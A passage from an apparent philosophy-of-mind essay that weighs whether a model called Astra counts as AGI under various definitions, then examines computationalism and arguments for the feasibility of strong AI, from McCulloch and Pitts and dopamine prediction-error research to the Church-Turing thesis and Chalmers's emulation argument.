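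Lasting learning is the most likely real shortfall. People learn their colleagues' names and habits and get better at a job over months. If a model's only lasting memory is a scratchpad, it has to do all of this through its notes. That may work for names, but it seems much less likely to work for skills that people pick up through practice and can't put into words, such as sensing when a client is about to lose patience. Bodily skills are an even simpler case, because Astra is software and threading a needle requires at least a robot arm and the ability to control it.

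Missing tests don't prove that Astra falls short on the whole list. But Huang said that AGI had arrived, so the burden of proof is his. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, whose own test supplied the most impressive number, wrote that the evidence to call Astra AGI was lacking.

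Rebecca Johnson goes further and thinks Astra hasn't achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good objection to the announcement, but it can't show that Astra falls short, because without a definition neither the claim nor its denial has a clear meaning. The remedy is to choose a definition and state it.

### The verdicts

| What "AGI" or "strong AI" means | Verdict on Astra | Deciding consideration |
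| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching humans on every psychological task | Not shown, and almost certainly false | Tasks that need a body, and learning that lasts |
| The same, leaving out tasks that need a body | Not shown, and probably false | Learning that lasts |
| Beating the median adult on all ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Undecided | Little evidence on social cognition or metacognition |
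| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Mixed office results, mostly without human scores |
| ARC Prize's definition: acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Shown for one kind of skill | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules |
| Chen and colleagues: broad and deep competence, as in an individual person | Met, if their argument works | Earlier models had already met it |
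| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended competence through language | Met | The first large language models had already met it |
| Searle's strong AI: having a mind because of the program | Undecided | Test scores can't settle it |

Brockman's remark that it is "not unreasonable" to feel we are in the AGI era is compatible with every row, because he let his listeners choose the definition. Huang made the more definite claim that AGI arrived with Astra. No row supports this, because AGI had already arrived before September 2026 under the two definitions Astra meets, and nobody has shown that it has arrived under the others.

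## Are human mental functions computations of the brain?

Nobody has shown that any machine meets the standard for strong AI, so its feasibility is still an open question. The best-known argument that it is feasible begins with computationalism, the view that mental functions are computations the brain carries out. If recognizing a sister's voice depends only on the pattern of states in the brain, something other than a brain might do it too.

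Judging this premise requires deciding whether the brain computes at all and, if it does, how many of its mental functions are computations. People often mistake good evidence about a few functions for evidence about all of them. It is also a mistake to reject the premise because brains don't look like laptops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that computationalists mean the mind is literally a computing system, but that such a system need not be programmable. For example, a Turing machine that can only add one to a binary number is not programmable but still computes.

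### Neurons that follow logic

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes a simplified neuron that either fires or doesn't. It fires if the number of its inputs that fired one step earlier reaches its threshold, unless even one inhibitory input is active. The thresholds and the wiring never change.

Their main example was an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat, but if it stays there, the person feels only cold. Besides a receptor for heat and one for cold, a net that does this needs four neurons:

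- The relay has a threshold of 1 and fires one step after the cold receptor.
- The detector has a threshold of 1. The relay excites it and the cold receptor inhibits it, so it fires when cold has just stopped.
- The heat neuron has a threshold of 1 and takes inputs from the heat receptor and the detector.
- The cold neuron has a threshold of 2 and takes inputs from the relay and the cold receptor, so it fires only when cold has lasted two steps.

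| Step | What fires if the touch lasts one step | What fires if the touch continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cold receptor | Cold receptor |
| 2 | Relay | Cold receptor, relay |
| 3 | Detector | Cold receptor, relay, cold neuron |
| 4 | Heat neuron | Cold receptor, relay, cold neuron |

The net fails when a long touch ends. The cold receptor stops firing while the relay is still firing, so the detector fires and the person should feel heat after all. Adding a neuron that fires a step after the relay and inhibits the detector fixes this, because the detector can then respond only to cold that lasted a single step.

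McCulloch and Pitts also said that such a net, given a tape it can read and write, can compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. Without the tape, it can compute fewer of them. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* classifies these nets as finite-state automata, which are in effect Turing machines without tapes.

Very simple cells can compute when wired correctly. This doesn't establish that real neurons compute this way, because their thresholds vary and learning changes their wiring. McCulloch and Pitts, who knew this, showed that a fixed net could imitate one that learns, but they insisted that the imitation was not a factual explanation of learning.

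### The same state in different materials

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were a particular state of human neurons, a Martian made of silicon could not be in pain, even if it winced and avoided whatever had hurt it. Putnam thought such a Martian could be in pain, and concluded that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning how it responds to the senses, affects other states and leads to behaviour. He proposed that mental states have the same kind of role as states in a Turing machine, except that each state determines only the probability of the next.

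The first part of the argument, multiple realizability, doesn't establish the second, that mental functions are computations. Mousetraps can be made of wood, steel or plastic, because their role makes them mousetraps. But trapping a mouse isn't a computation, because the trap has to hold the mouse, and a pattern of voltages can't do that. A mental function is a computation only if the right pattern of states is enough to produce it. Someone could accept that a Martian feels pain and still think that pain requires some physical process that neurons and Martian silicon share.

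The Martian is also imaginary. Anyone who doubts that silicon could support pain will doubt that such a Martian could exist, so the example mostly shows what computationalists are willing to believe. Real animals are better evidence, but they all have neurons, so they can't show whether pain is possible without them.

### Thoughts with parts

In 1972, Ned Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out another problem with Putnam's version. It identified each mental state with one state of a machine that has a finite number of states. But people could think an unlimited number of thoughts if they had unlimited time and memory. For example, if you can think that Ann is late, you can also think that Bob believes Ann is late, and that Carol doubts that Bob believes it.

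Fodor's solution was a language of thought, in which the brain builds complex symbols from simple ones. With symbols for 1,000 people and 100 verbs, it could form nearly 100 million thoughts (1,000 × 999 × 100) about what one person does to another. This would also explain why people who can think one thought can think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts use the same three symbols in a different order.

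Symbols also help explain how reasoning can be a physical process. A rule such as "from 'P and Q', write 'P'" refers only to the shapes and positions of symbols, so a mechanism can follow it without understanding anything, yet the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes this as a proof that reasoning can be based on meanings and also be caused by physical states, but adds that such a proof is weak evidence that the theory is true.

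Fodor's argument applies to states such as beliefs and desires, whose contents a sentence can express, but not directly to itches, moods or the ability to balance. Critics dispute it even for beliefs and desires. Some say that a neural network, a set of simple connected units with adjustable connections, can have families of related thoughts without containing anything like sentences. Others think Fodor exaggerated how orderly thought is, particularly in animals.

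These criticisms weaken computationalism less than they weaken Fodor's theory. A neural network also computes, because it turns patterns of input into patterns of output according to rules. If the critics are right, the brain computes in a different way from the one Fodor proposed.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesized that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, meaning action with the same scope as ours. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds structures made of symbols and can create, copy, change and destroy them. If the hypothesis is right, any large enough system of this kind can be organized to have general intelligence, and anything that has general intelligence, including a person, is a physical symbol system.

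Some of their evidence came from programs. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic, and its proof of one theorem was simpler than the book's. They also compared the steps of later programs with what people said while thinking aloud about a puzzle. To argue for necessity, they relied partly on the lack of any specific rival account of intelligence.

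A program that proves theorems is evidence that symbols are sufficient for proving theorems, but it isn't good evidence that people prove them the same way, just as we learn little about how a child multiplies by studying a calculator. The comparisons with people thinking aloud are better evidence, but they cover only steps that people can put into words.

The lack of rivals was also temporary, since modern language models learn billions of numerical connection strengths and nobody gives them symbols for Ann or lateness. These models do run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. But a defender of the necessity claim can't use that to show that the intelligent part of the system works with symbols, because a digital computer can also run a model of a waterfall. The necessity claim therefore looks weaker than it did in 1976, although computationalism doesn't depend on it.

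### Computational explanations in neuroscience

The arguments so far are much stronger because researchers have found computations in the brain. One example is the control of eye movements. When you glance at a clock, your brain sends the eye muscles a short burst of signals that controls how fast the eyes move. Keeping them on the clock requires a steady signal for position. The brain gets this position signal by adding up the velocity over time, an operation called integration. Groups of neurons in the brainstem maintain this running total, and if an injury damages them, the eyes drift back towards the centre after each glance.

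A mathematical description of what the brain does is little evidence that the brain is computing. A storm doesn't compute its path, even though meteorologists can. To show that the brain computes a quantity, researchers need to find a signal that varies with the quantity and show that other parts of the brain use it, as they have done in the eye-movement case.

Many other explanations in psychology have a similar form. For example, researchers explain how we see an object's size by supposing that the visual system combines the size of the image on the retina with an estimate of distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits models based on probability theory with many such successes, but reports that scientists still have no well-confirmed theory of how neurons would carry out Turing-style computation on symbols. The evidence from neuroscience is stronger for the claim that the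 brain computes than for Fodor's account of how it does so.

### Learning from reward at three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that suits the task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

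Consider a monkey that sometimes gets a drop of juice shortly after a light comes on. At the computational level, its task is to estimate how much reward is coming, which would help it choose what to do. Reward counts for a little less the later it arrives.

At the algorithmic level, one way to form this estimate is temporal-difference learning. The learner gives each situation a value V, its current estimate of the reward to come. When one situation follows another, it calculates a prediction error:

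d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and g is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. The error d is positive if things turn out better than expected and negative if they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of d to V(now).

Let the juice be worth 1 and g be 0.9. The monkey expects nothing before the light, because it comes on without warning, and nothing more after the juice. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the learner adds a fifth of each error, the light's value rises to 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten, and eventually settles near 1. The errors are then:

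| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juice arrives with no light before it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At the level of implementation, the leading candidate for d is the activity of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this formula with recordings from monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. After training, they fired in a burst at the signal that predicted the juice, and their firing did not change when the juice arrived. When the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. These recordings match all four rows of the table.

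They also help to choose between algorithms. A learner could instead arrive at the same value for the light by remembering every trial and averaging the results, but that method doesn't require a signal that moves from the juice to the light during learning.

Later experiments tested whether the brain uses the signal. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, it learns little about a light that accompanies the tone, because the sugar is no surprise. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned more about the light, as they should if the burst of activity acts as a prediction error.

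### Challenges to the dopamine account

Jeong and colleagues (2022) rejected this interpretation in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that an animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to the drops grew over time. If dopamine signaled prediction error, the response should have shrunk or stayed the same as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

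Coddington and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, suggested that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns and does not carry the error. Qian and colleagues (2025) instead defended temporal-difference learning in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when nothing signalled the extra rewards, but not when a second cue did. The retrospective theory did not predict this difference, but a temporal-difference model did if it properly represented the time between trials.

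The 1997 match is therefore real, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret it. All the rival accounts are computational, so the dispute is about which computation the brain performs. This gives computationalists only limited support, because if they could always find some computation to fit the data, the data would never test whether the brain computes. Stronger support comes from particular models that made risky predictions, such as the dip when the juice fails to arrive.

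### Can a rock compute?

Putnam later turned against his own theory. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a simple kind. If so, the brain does compute, but we learn nothing about the brain from that fact.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with Putnam's example. Putnam compares a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam uses "A" for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for those in the other three. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine would. Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in his wall were running WordStar, a word processor.

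Chalmers replies that a machine's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 408 for 17 × 24 would have shown 432 if someone had typed 18 × 24. But if a gust of wind had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's labels don't cover, and nothing would have ensured that a B state came next.

Chalmers shows that this reply isn't sufficient by itself. If the rock contains parts that work as a clock and a dial that stays wherever it is set, we can label the rock's states so that it follows the rules of any machine that takes no input, even in circumstances that never arise. Chalmers concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. A better description has inputs and many parts, with rules for how each part's next state depends on the others. A physical system carries out that computation only if it has a separate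 physical part for each part in the description, and every combination of their states leads to the result the rules specify.

Almost nothing passes this test by accident. A system could pass through clever labelling alone only if each part kept a record of what all the parts had been doing. A three-part system like this would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such systems are logically possible and that his definition should exclude them, but no real rock or wall is built this way.

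Labelling also relies on computation done outside the wall, because whoever matches the wall's molecules with WordStar must already know each step that WordStar would take. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that one could pair the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the program's steps in the same way, even though the list of numbers hasn't computed anything.

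Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that over a limited time any such object goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. That might matter to whether the object has experiences. It doesn't matter for performance, because an ability includes what would have happened with other inputs. For example, a pupil who can say only "408" can't multiply, because they would get other problems wrong.

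A more modest worry is that one object can carry out several computations at once, as Shagrir emphasizes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. He thinks this undermines the claim that carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind. It's less of a problem for the claim that the brain computes. But researchers may need to know what a signal is for, as well as how the neurons interact, to tell which of the brain's computations explains what a person does.

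### The steam engine governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the mind might be a dynamical system, in which quantities continuously affect one another. His example was the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If it slows down, they drop and let in more steam.

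For arms of length L on a spindle turning at s radians per second, the angle θ at which they settle satisfies

cos θ = 9.8 / (L × s²)

If the governor's arms are 0.3 metres long, their angle is about 24 degrees at 57 turns a minute and 48 degrees at 67. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor has no such steps. The speed and the angle continuously affect each other, and van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed.

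The governor is a good example of control without computation, since it works only because its arms have weight and its valve blocks steam. Computationalism could be false, because the whole brain might have worked like the governor. Parts of walking and keeping one's balance may well work this way, since they depend on the springiness of tendons and the weight of the legs.

A dynamical system can also be a computer. The voltages in a laptop change continuously, but the laptop still computes, because its programs depend only on which of a few ranges each voltage falls into. A computational description leaves out how long each step takes, but computationalists can add this. They can also include the body and its surroundings by treating them as the source of inputs and the target of outputs. Van Gelder's alternative is least convincing for tasks that involve absent things. To plan next week's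 meals, a person has to keep track of food that isn't there, and it's hard to see how they could do that without something in the brain that stands for the food.

### Neither digital nor analogue

Piccinini and Bahar, in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), accept that the brain computes but deny that it does so like a digital computer. Digital computation works on strings of digits, and analogue computation works on continuous quantities such as voltage. Neurons communicate mostly by spikes, or brief electrical pulses. Piccinini and Bahar argue that a train of spikes is neither digital nor analogue, because it varies by degrees like a continuous signal but consists of separate events.

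McCulloch and Pitts treated a spike as a 1 and its absence as a 0. Each digit in a binary string matters, so changing the last digit of 1011 turns eleven into ten. But if a neuron's message lies in how often it fires, losing one spike out of forty changes the message by only a fortieth. Also, no clock divides a neuron's spikes into time slots, so there is often no fact about where one digit ends and the next begins.

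Piccinini still counts this as computation. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), he explains that the rules depend on features such as the frequency and timing of spikes, which other materials could also have. That fits the definition of computation used here, in which only the pattern matters. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, he says he knows of no refutation of the 2013 argument, and that informed writers more or less agree that neural computation in general isn't digital, though he is assessing his own argument. The philosopher Corey Maley, for one, thinks the brain is better described as an analogue computer.

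If Piccinini and Bahar are right, the premise holds only in a weaker form, that mental functions are computations of some kind. The theory of universal machines is about digital computation, so applying it to brains requires a further argument that a digital machine can do what spikes do, at least closely enough.

### Some functions or all of them

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* takes the main question to be how much of the mind's functioning is computational. Fodor, who did as much as anyone to promote the theory, thought only a limited part was. He wrote in 2000 that it "hadn't occurred to" him that anyone could think the theory was a very large part of the truth about the mind.

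Fodor's main doubt concerned inference to the best explanation. If you come home to a wet kitchen floor, you might suspect the dishwasher until you remember that your son has a new water pistol. Almost anything you know could be relevant, and which explanation is simplest depends on all your other beliefs. Fodor argued that Turing-style computation responds only to the parts of a symbol and their arrangement. Relevance and simplicity aren't properties of that kind, so this sort of thinking may not be Turing-style computation, and he thought nobody had a promising alternative.

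Critics have attacked nearly every step. Some say that the right computations can be sensitive to relevance. Others say that people don't consult all their beliefs and rely on shortcuts that often fail. A third group thinks there are promising alternatives, such as neural networks. This third reply has become stronger since 2000. Language models can suggest the water pistol if someone mentions the son's birthday, so at least one kind of computation can pick out a relevant fact from a long text. That makes it harder to maintain that computation can't do this, though it doesn't show that the brain does it by computation.

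There is strong evidence that some mental functions are computations of the brain. For both eye control and learning from reward, models specify the quantities involved, signals in the brain vary with those quantities, and experiments or injuries show that the signals matter. None of the objections undermines these cases. The rock has no such organization, the governor is a different kind of device, and Piccinini and Bahar's argument concerns what kind of computation the brain performs.

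The evidence that all mental functions are computations of the brain is much weaker. Computationalists can point out that the list of successes has grown and that nobody has found a mental function that clearly isn't a computation. But the list is a biased sample, because scientists study the functions that are easiest to measure and model. Learning to expect juice, for example, is much simpler than comforting a grieving friend. The claim is a reasonable working hypothesis, but the evidence isn't strong enough to treat it as an established premise.

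## From the brain to a machine: the argument step by step

The best-known argument that strong AI is feasible has two versions, and only one of them needs the premise that mental functions are computations. Since that premise is still a working hypothesis, anyone assessing the argument has to determine which version a writer is using and, if it omits the premise, what must replace it. The usual mistake is to substitute the Church-Turing thesis, which is not about whether mental functions are computations.

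### Two versions of the argument

The first version starts from what the brain computes:

1. Every mental function that people use in psychological tasks is a computation carried out by the brain.
2. A Turing machine could carry out each of these computations.
3. A universal machine can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given the right program and enough memory and time.
4. No law of logic or nature forbids a universal machine with enough memory and speed for the tasks.
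5. A machine that carried out the brain's computations in time, and had suitable senses and limbs, would do the tasks as well as people do.
6. Therefore strong AI is feasible in principle.

The second version starts from the brain as a physical object:

1. The brain is a physical system, and how well people do psychological tasks depends on how it works.
2. Given enough memory and time, a digital machine could simulate the brain as closely as the tasks require.
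3. No law of logic or nature forbids a digital machine with enough memory and speed for the tasks.
4. A machine that simulated the brain this closely in time, and had suitable senses and limbs, would do the tasks as well as people do.
5. Therefore strong AI is feasible in principle.

Both versions need the premises about memory, speed, senses and limbs. The second replaces computationalism with the claim that a machine could simulate the brain, which might be true even if the brain computes nothing. For example, Watt's governor controls a steam engine without computing, but a computer could calculate the angle of the governor's arms from moment to moment and have a motor set the valve to match.

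A simulation can't always replace the real thing. A simulated stomach, for example, can't digest food. But the brain contributes to a task mainly by sending signals to the muscles, and a machine that computes those signals can send them to a robot's motors instead.

Both versions also need a final step, because a simulation of one person's brain would have only that person's abilities, and no single person meets the human standard on every task. The machine would have to simulate a radiologist, a cellist, a Finnish speaker and many others, and pass each task to the right one. That would be clumsy, but if one brain can be simulated in principle, it is hard to see what law would forbid simulating a thousand.

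### What universality adds

Turing explained universality in 1950 with a simple machine. A wheel has three positions and clicks to the next one every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in the third position. We can describe this machine completely with a note about the lamp and a six-entry table that gives the next position for each combination of wheel position and lever setting.

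Turing called a machine that jumps between distinct states a discrete-state machine. Given a table of how such a machine changes state, a person or a digital computer can work out what it will do next. One computer can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine if it has enough storage, enough speed and a program for that machine. The same principle applies to Turing's example of a wheel with 3 states and to the computer then running at Manchester, which he estimated had about 10^50,000 states.

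Turing then used universality to simplify his question. Asking whether any discrete-state machine could do well in the imitation game is equivalent to asking whether one particular computer could do well with more storage, more speed and a suitable program. Universality reduces a search through all possible machines to a search through all possible programs, but it doesn't tell us whether any program would do well. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

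Both versions of the argument need a separate premise about memory and speed. A PC that needed a year for each sentence could not comfort a grieving friend, and one that ran out of memory could not finish the sentence. This premise is easy to overlook. The University of Liverpool's lecture notes, *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI*, conclude that software matters and hardware doesn't, because if intelligence can be programmed, an ordinary PC could run the program, "even if only slowly".

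### Misreading the Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis covers only fixed procedures. Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines these as finite lists of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. So the thesis implies nothing about brains or other natural systems unless someone first shows that they work by following such instructions.

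Many writers have thought otherwise. Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". It also quotes Searle, who wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the brain. He and the Churchlands disagreed about machine minds, but they made much the same mistake. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had warned others about it, and was astonished to find it in an encyclopedia entry that he had written himself, as he reported in The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

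The halting problem shows that the Churchlands' claim is false. If we number all possible Turing machines, we can define h(n) as 1 if machine n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This function follows a definite rule, but no Turing machine can compute it.

Some imaginary machines can compute h(n), which is 1 if machine n stops and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a machine takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it can finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find h(n), it writes 0 on an answer square and then imitates machine n step by step. If machine n stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds, the answer square holds h(n).

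A real machine with moving parts couldn't keep speeding up like this, because its parts would soon have to move faster than light. But the example still shows that logic alone doesn't limit machines to what a Turing machine can do. Copeland says it is an open empirical question whether physics limits them in this way.

### The physical thesis that each version needs

In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) distinguishes two claims about physical systems that people confuse with the Church-Turing thesis. The modest claim is that a Turing machine could compute anything that a physical system computes. The bold claim is that a Turing machine could reproduce the way any physical system turns inputs into outputs, whether or not that system computes.

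The first version of the feasibility argument needs the modest claim to get from "the brain computes" to "a Turing machine could do the same". Piccinini thinks the modest claim is plausible for brains. The known designs for machines that would violate it rely on exotic resources, such as peculiar kinds of spacetime, and there is little reason to think that neurons can use them. But the modest claim applies only to systems that compute, so it can't help show that the brain computes, which requires evidence about the brain itself.

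If Piccinini and Bahar are right that neural computation isn't digital, a Turing machine would have to approximate the brain's spikes closely enough to get the same results. The first version of the argument would then rely on much the same claim about simulation as the second, and computationalism would contribute less than people usually assume.

The bold claim would be more than enough to support the second version, but it is false if anything in nature is truly random, because no Turing machine can compute a truly random sequence. It is also hard to state precisely, because physicists usually describe the world with quantities that vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine works with strings of separate symbols. Even if the claim were true, it would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, so it wouldn't support computationalism as an account of what is special about minds.

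Fortunately, the second version can do without the bold claim, because the tasks don't require an exact copy of anything. It needs only this physical thesis:

*For every psychological task, a digital machine with a source of random numbers could, given enough memory and time, simulate the relevant processes in a human brain closely enough to do the task as well as the person does.*

This is weaker than the principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", because it covers only brains and doesn't require the simulation to be perfect. But it isn't trivial. Piccinini points out that a computer can approximate anything if we accept any amount of error, but that it can't approximate some systems under a strict standard. The second version therefore depends on a middle standard, strict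 enough to preserve the person's performance and loose enough for a digital machine to meet.

No theorem establishes that the brain allows such a middle standard, but there is evidence that it does. Neuroscientists already describe many neural processes with equations that computers can solve approximately, and nobody has identified a process in the brain that contributes to performance and can't be described this way. Copeland considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute. The thesis looks likely, but future discoveries about the brain could overturn it.

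### Continuity, chance and chaos

Turing considered the objection that a digital computer, which moves in jumps from one state to another, can't be expected to mimic the brain. According to this objection, the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

Turing accepted that the nervous system is continuous, but denied that the difference would show in the imitation game. He compared the brain with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. Asked for the value of π, such a machine gives an answer that is slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict exactly which answer it will give. But the computer can give the same sort of answer by choosing at random:

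| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, close to the true value of about 3.1416, and they vary as the analyser's might. An interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Strong AI requires even less, since a machine that answered 3.1416 every time would do the task better.

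Turing's reply works if the size of an impulse matters only up to some finite precision. It would fail if the brain worked like certain networks mathematicians have described, which could compute more than any Turing machine by using infinitely precise constants. That is hard to believe of a warm, wet brain. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and random jitter shifts it by about 0.1 millivolts. The neuron can then use only about 1,000 different levels, and ten binary digits are enough to distinguish 1,024. A digital machine that used twenty binary digits would record the voltage about a thousand times more finely than the neuron could use it.

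The same reply applies if some events in the brain are truly random. No program can predict such events, but Turing had already described computers with a random element, which in effect throw a die and act on the result. Such a computer can produce events with the right probabilities, and a person's skill presumably doesn't depend on the outcome of any one random event.

Chaos is a more serious problem for predicting what a person will do. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. In Turing's example, moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Suppose the error in a simulated brain starts at one part in a billion and doubles every tenth of a second. After 30 doublings, or 3 seconds, it is as large as the quantity itself. Starting with nine more decimal places of precision would extend the accurate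 prediction by only another 3 seconds. Piccinini cites chaos as one reason computers can't closely approximate every physical system.

But a simulation can perform tasks as well as a particular person without predicting exactly what that person would do. A simulated chess player might choose a different opening from the real player and play it just as well. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a real brain, yet people can still play chess consistently well. So whatever makes people good at tasks must survive small disturbances, and a simulation whose errors are no larger than those disturbances should preserve it.

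### Chalmers's emulation argument

The most influential statement of the second version comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a paper about whether machines will design ever more intelligent machines. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "emulation" a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. In outline, he argues:

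1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

To support the first premise, Chalmers points out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws, and that the brain seems to be no exception. J. R. Lucas argued against this kind of view in 1961, saying that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, shows that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Someone could also object, following Descartes, that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He sees little evidence for a nonphysical mind and adds that it might be possible to emulate a nonphysical process too, but he doesn't consider the matter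 entirely settled.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so they can emulate any machine made of such processes. The second is that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them, with no limit in sight. These reasons support different claims. The first is about what is possible in principle, while the premise is about what people will be able to do "before long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.

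An ordinary computer that simulates quantum particles exactly may need to track 2^n numbers for n particles with two states each. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will emulate a brain that way. The practical part of the premise therefore depends on the second reason, and on the hope that a much coarser simulation, perhaps at the level of individual neurons, will be close enough.

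Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the machine need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he agrees that they are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. This reply supports the feasibility of strong AI as defined here, because the performance standard doesn't restrict hardware, but it would not support the claim that a universal machine could meet that standard.

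The reply, taken to its limit, makes the conclusion almost too easy to reach. According to the Liverpool lecture notes, if any form of materialism is true, people already are intelligent machines made of molecules, and building more is possible even if we lack the technology. In 1950, Turing imagined engineers growing a complete person from a single skin cell. He said this would deserve the highest praise but that nobody would want to call it constructing a thinking machine, so he allowed only digital computers into his game. Anyone who claims strong AI is feasible should likewise say how much the machine would differ from a living brain.

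The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour. Searle and Block objected that an emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he sets the objection aside here by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, as in the performance standard.

The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers's published paper defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, and its examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would count, and so would a decision not to build the machine. A law of physics that made emulation impossible would not count, because then people would never have had the capacity. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, whose author had heard Chalmers give a version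 of the argument as a talk, complained that the phrase meant "absent anything that may get in the way". The argument would be worthless if the phrase were that broad. The post also complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, but the published paper does define it.

Chalmers says that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity, and that the choice doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal for judging feasibility. Suppose emulating a brain would cost a thousand times the world's yearly income. If that cost is a defeater, the argument can succeed even if nobody could ever afford the machine, but it shows only that strong AI is feasible in principle. If the cost means that people lack the capacity, the second premise is false until someone finds a cheaper way.

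### What follows if the brain is finite
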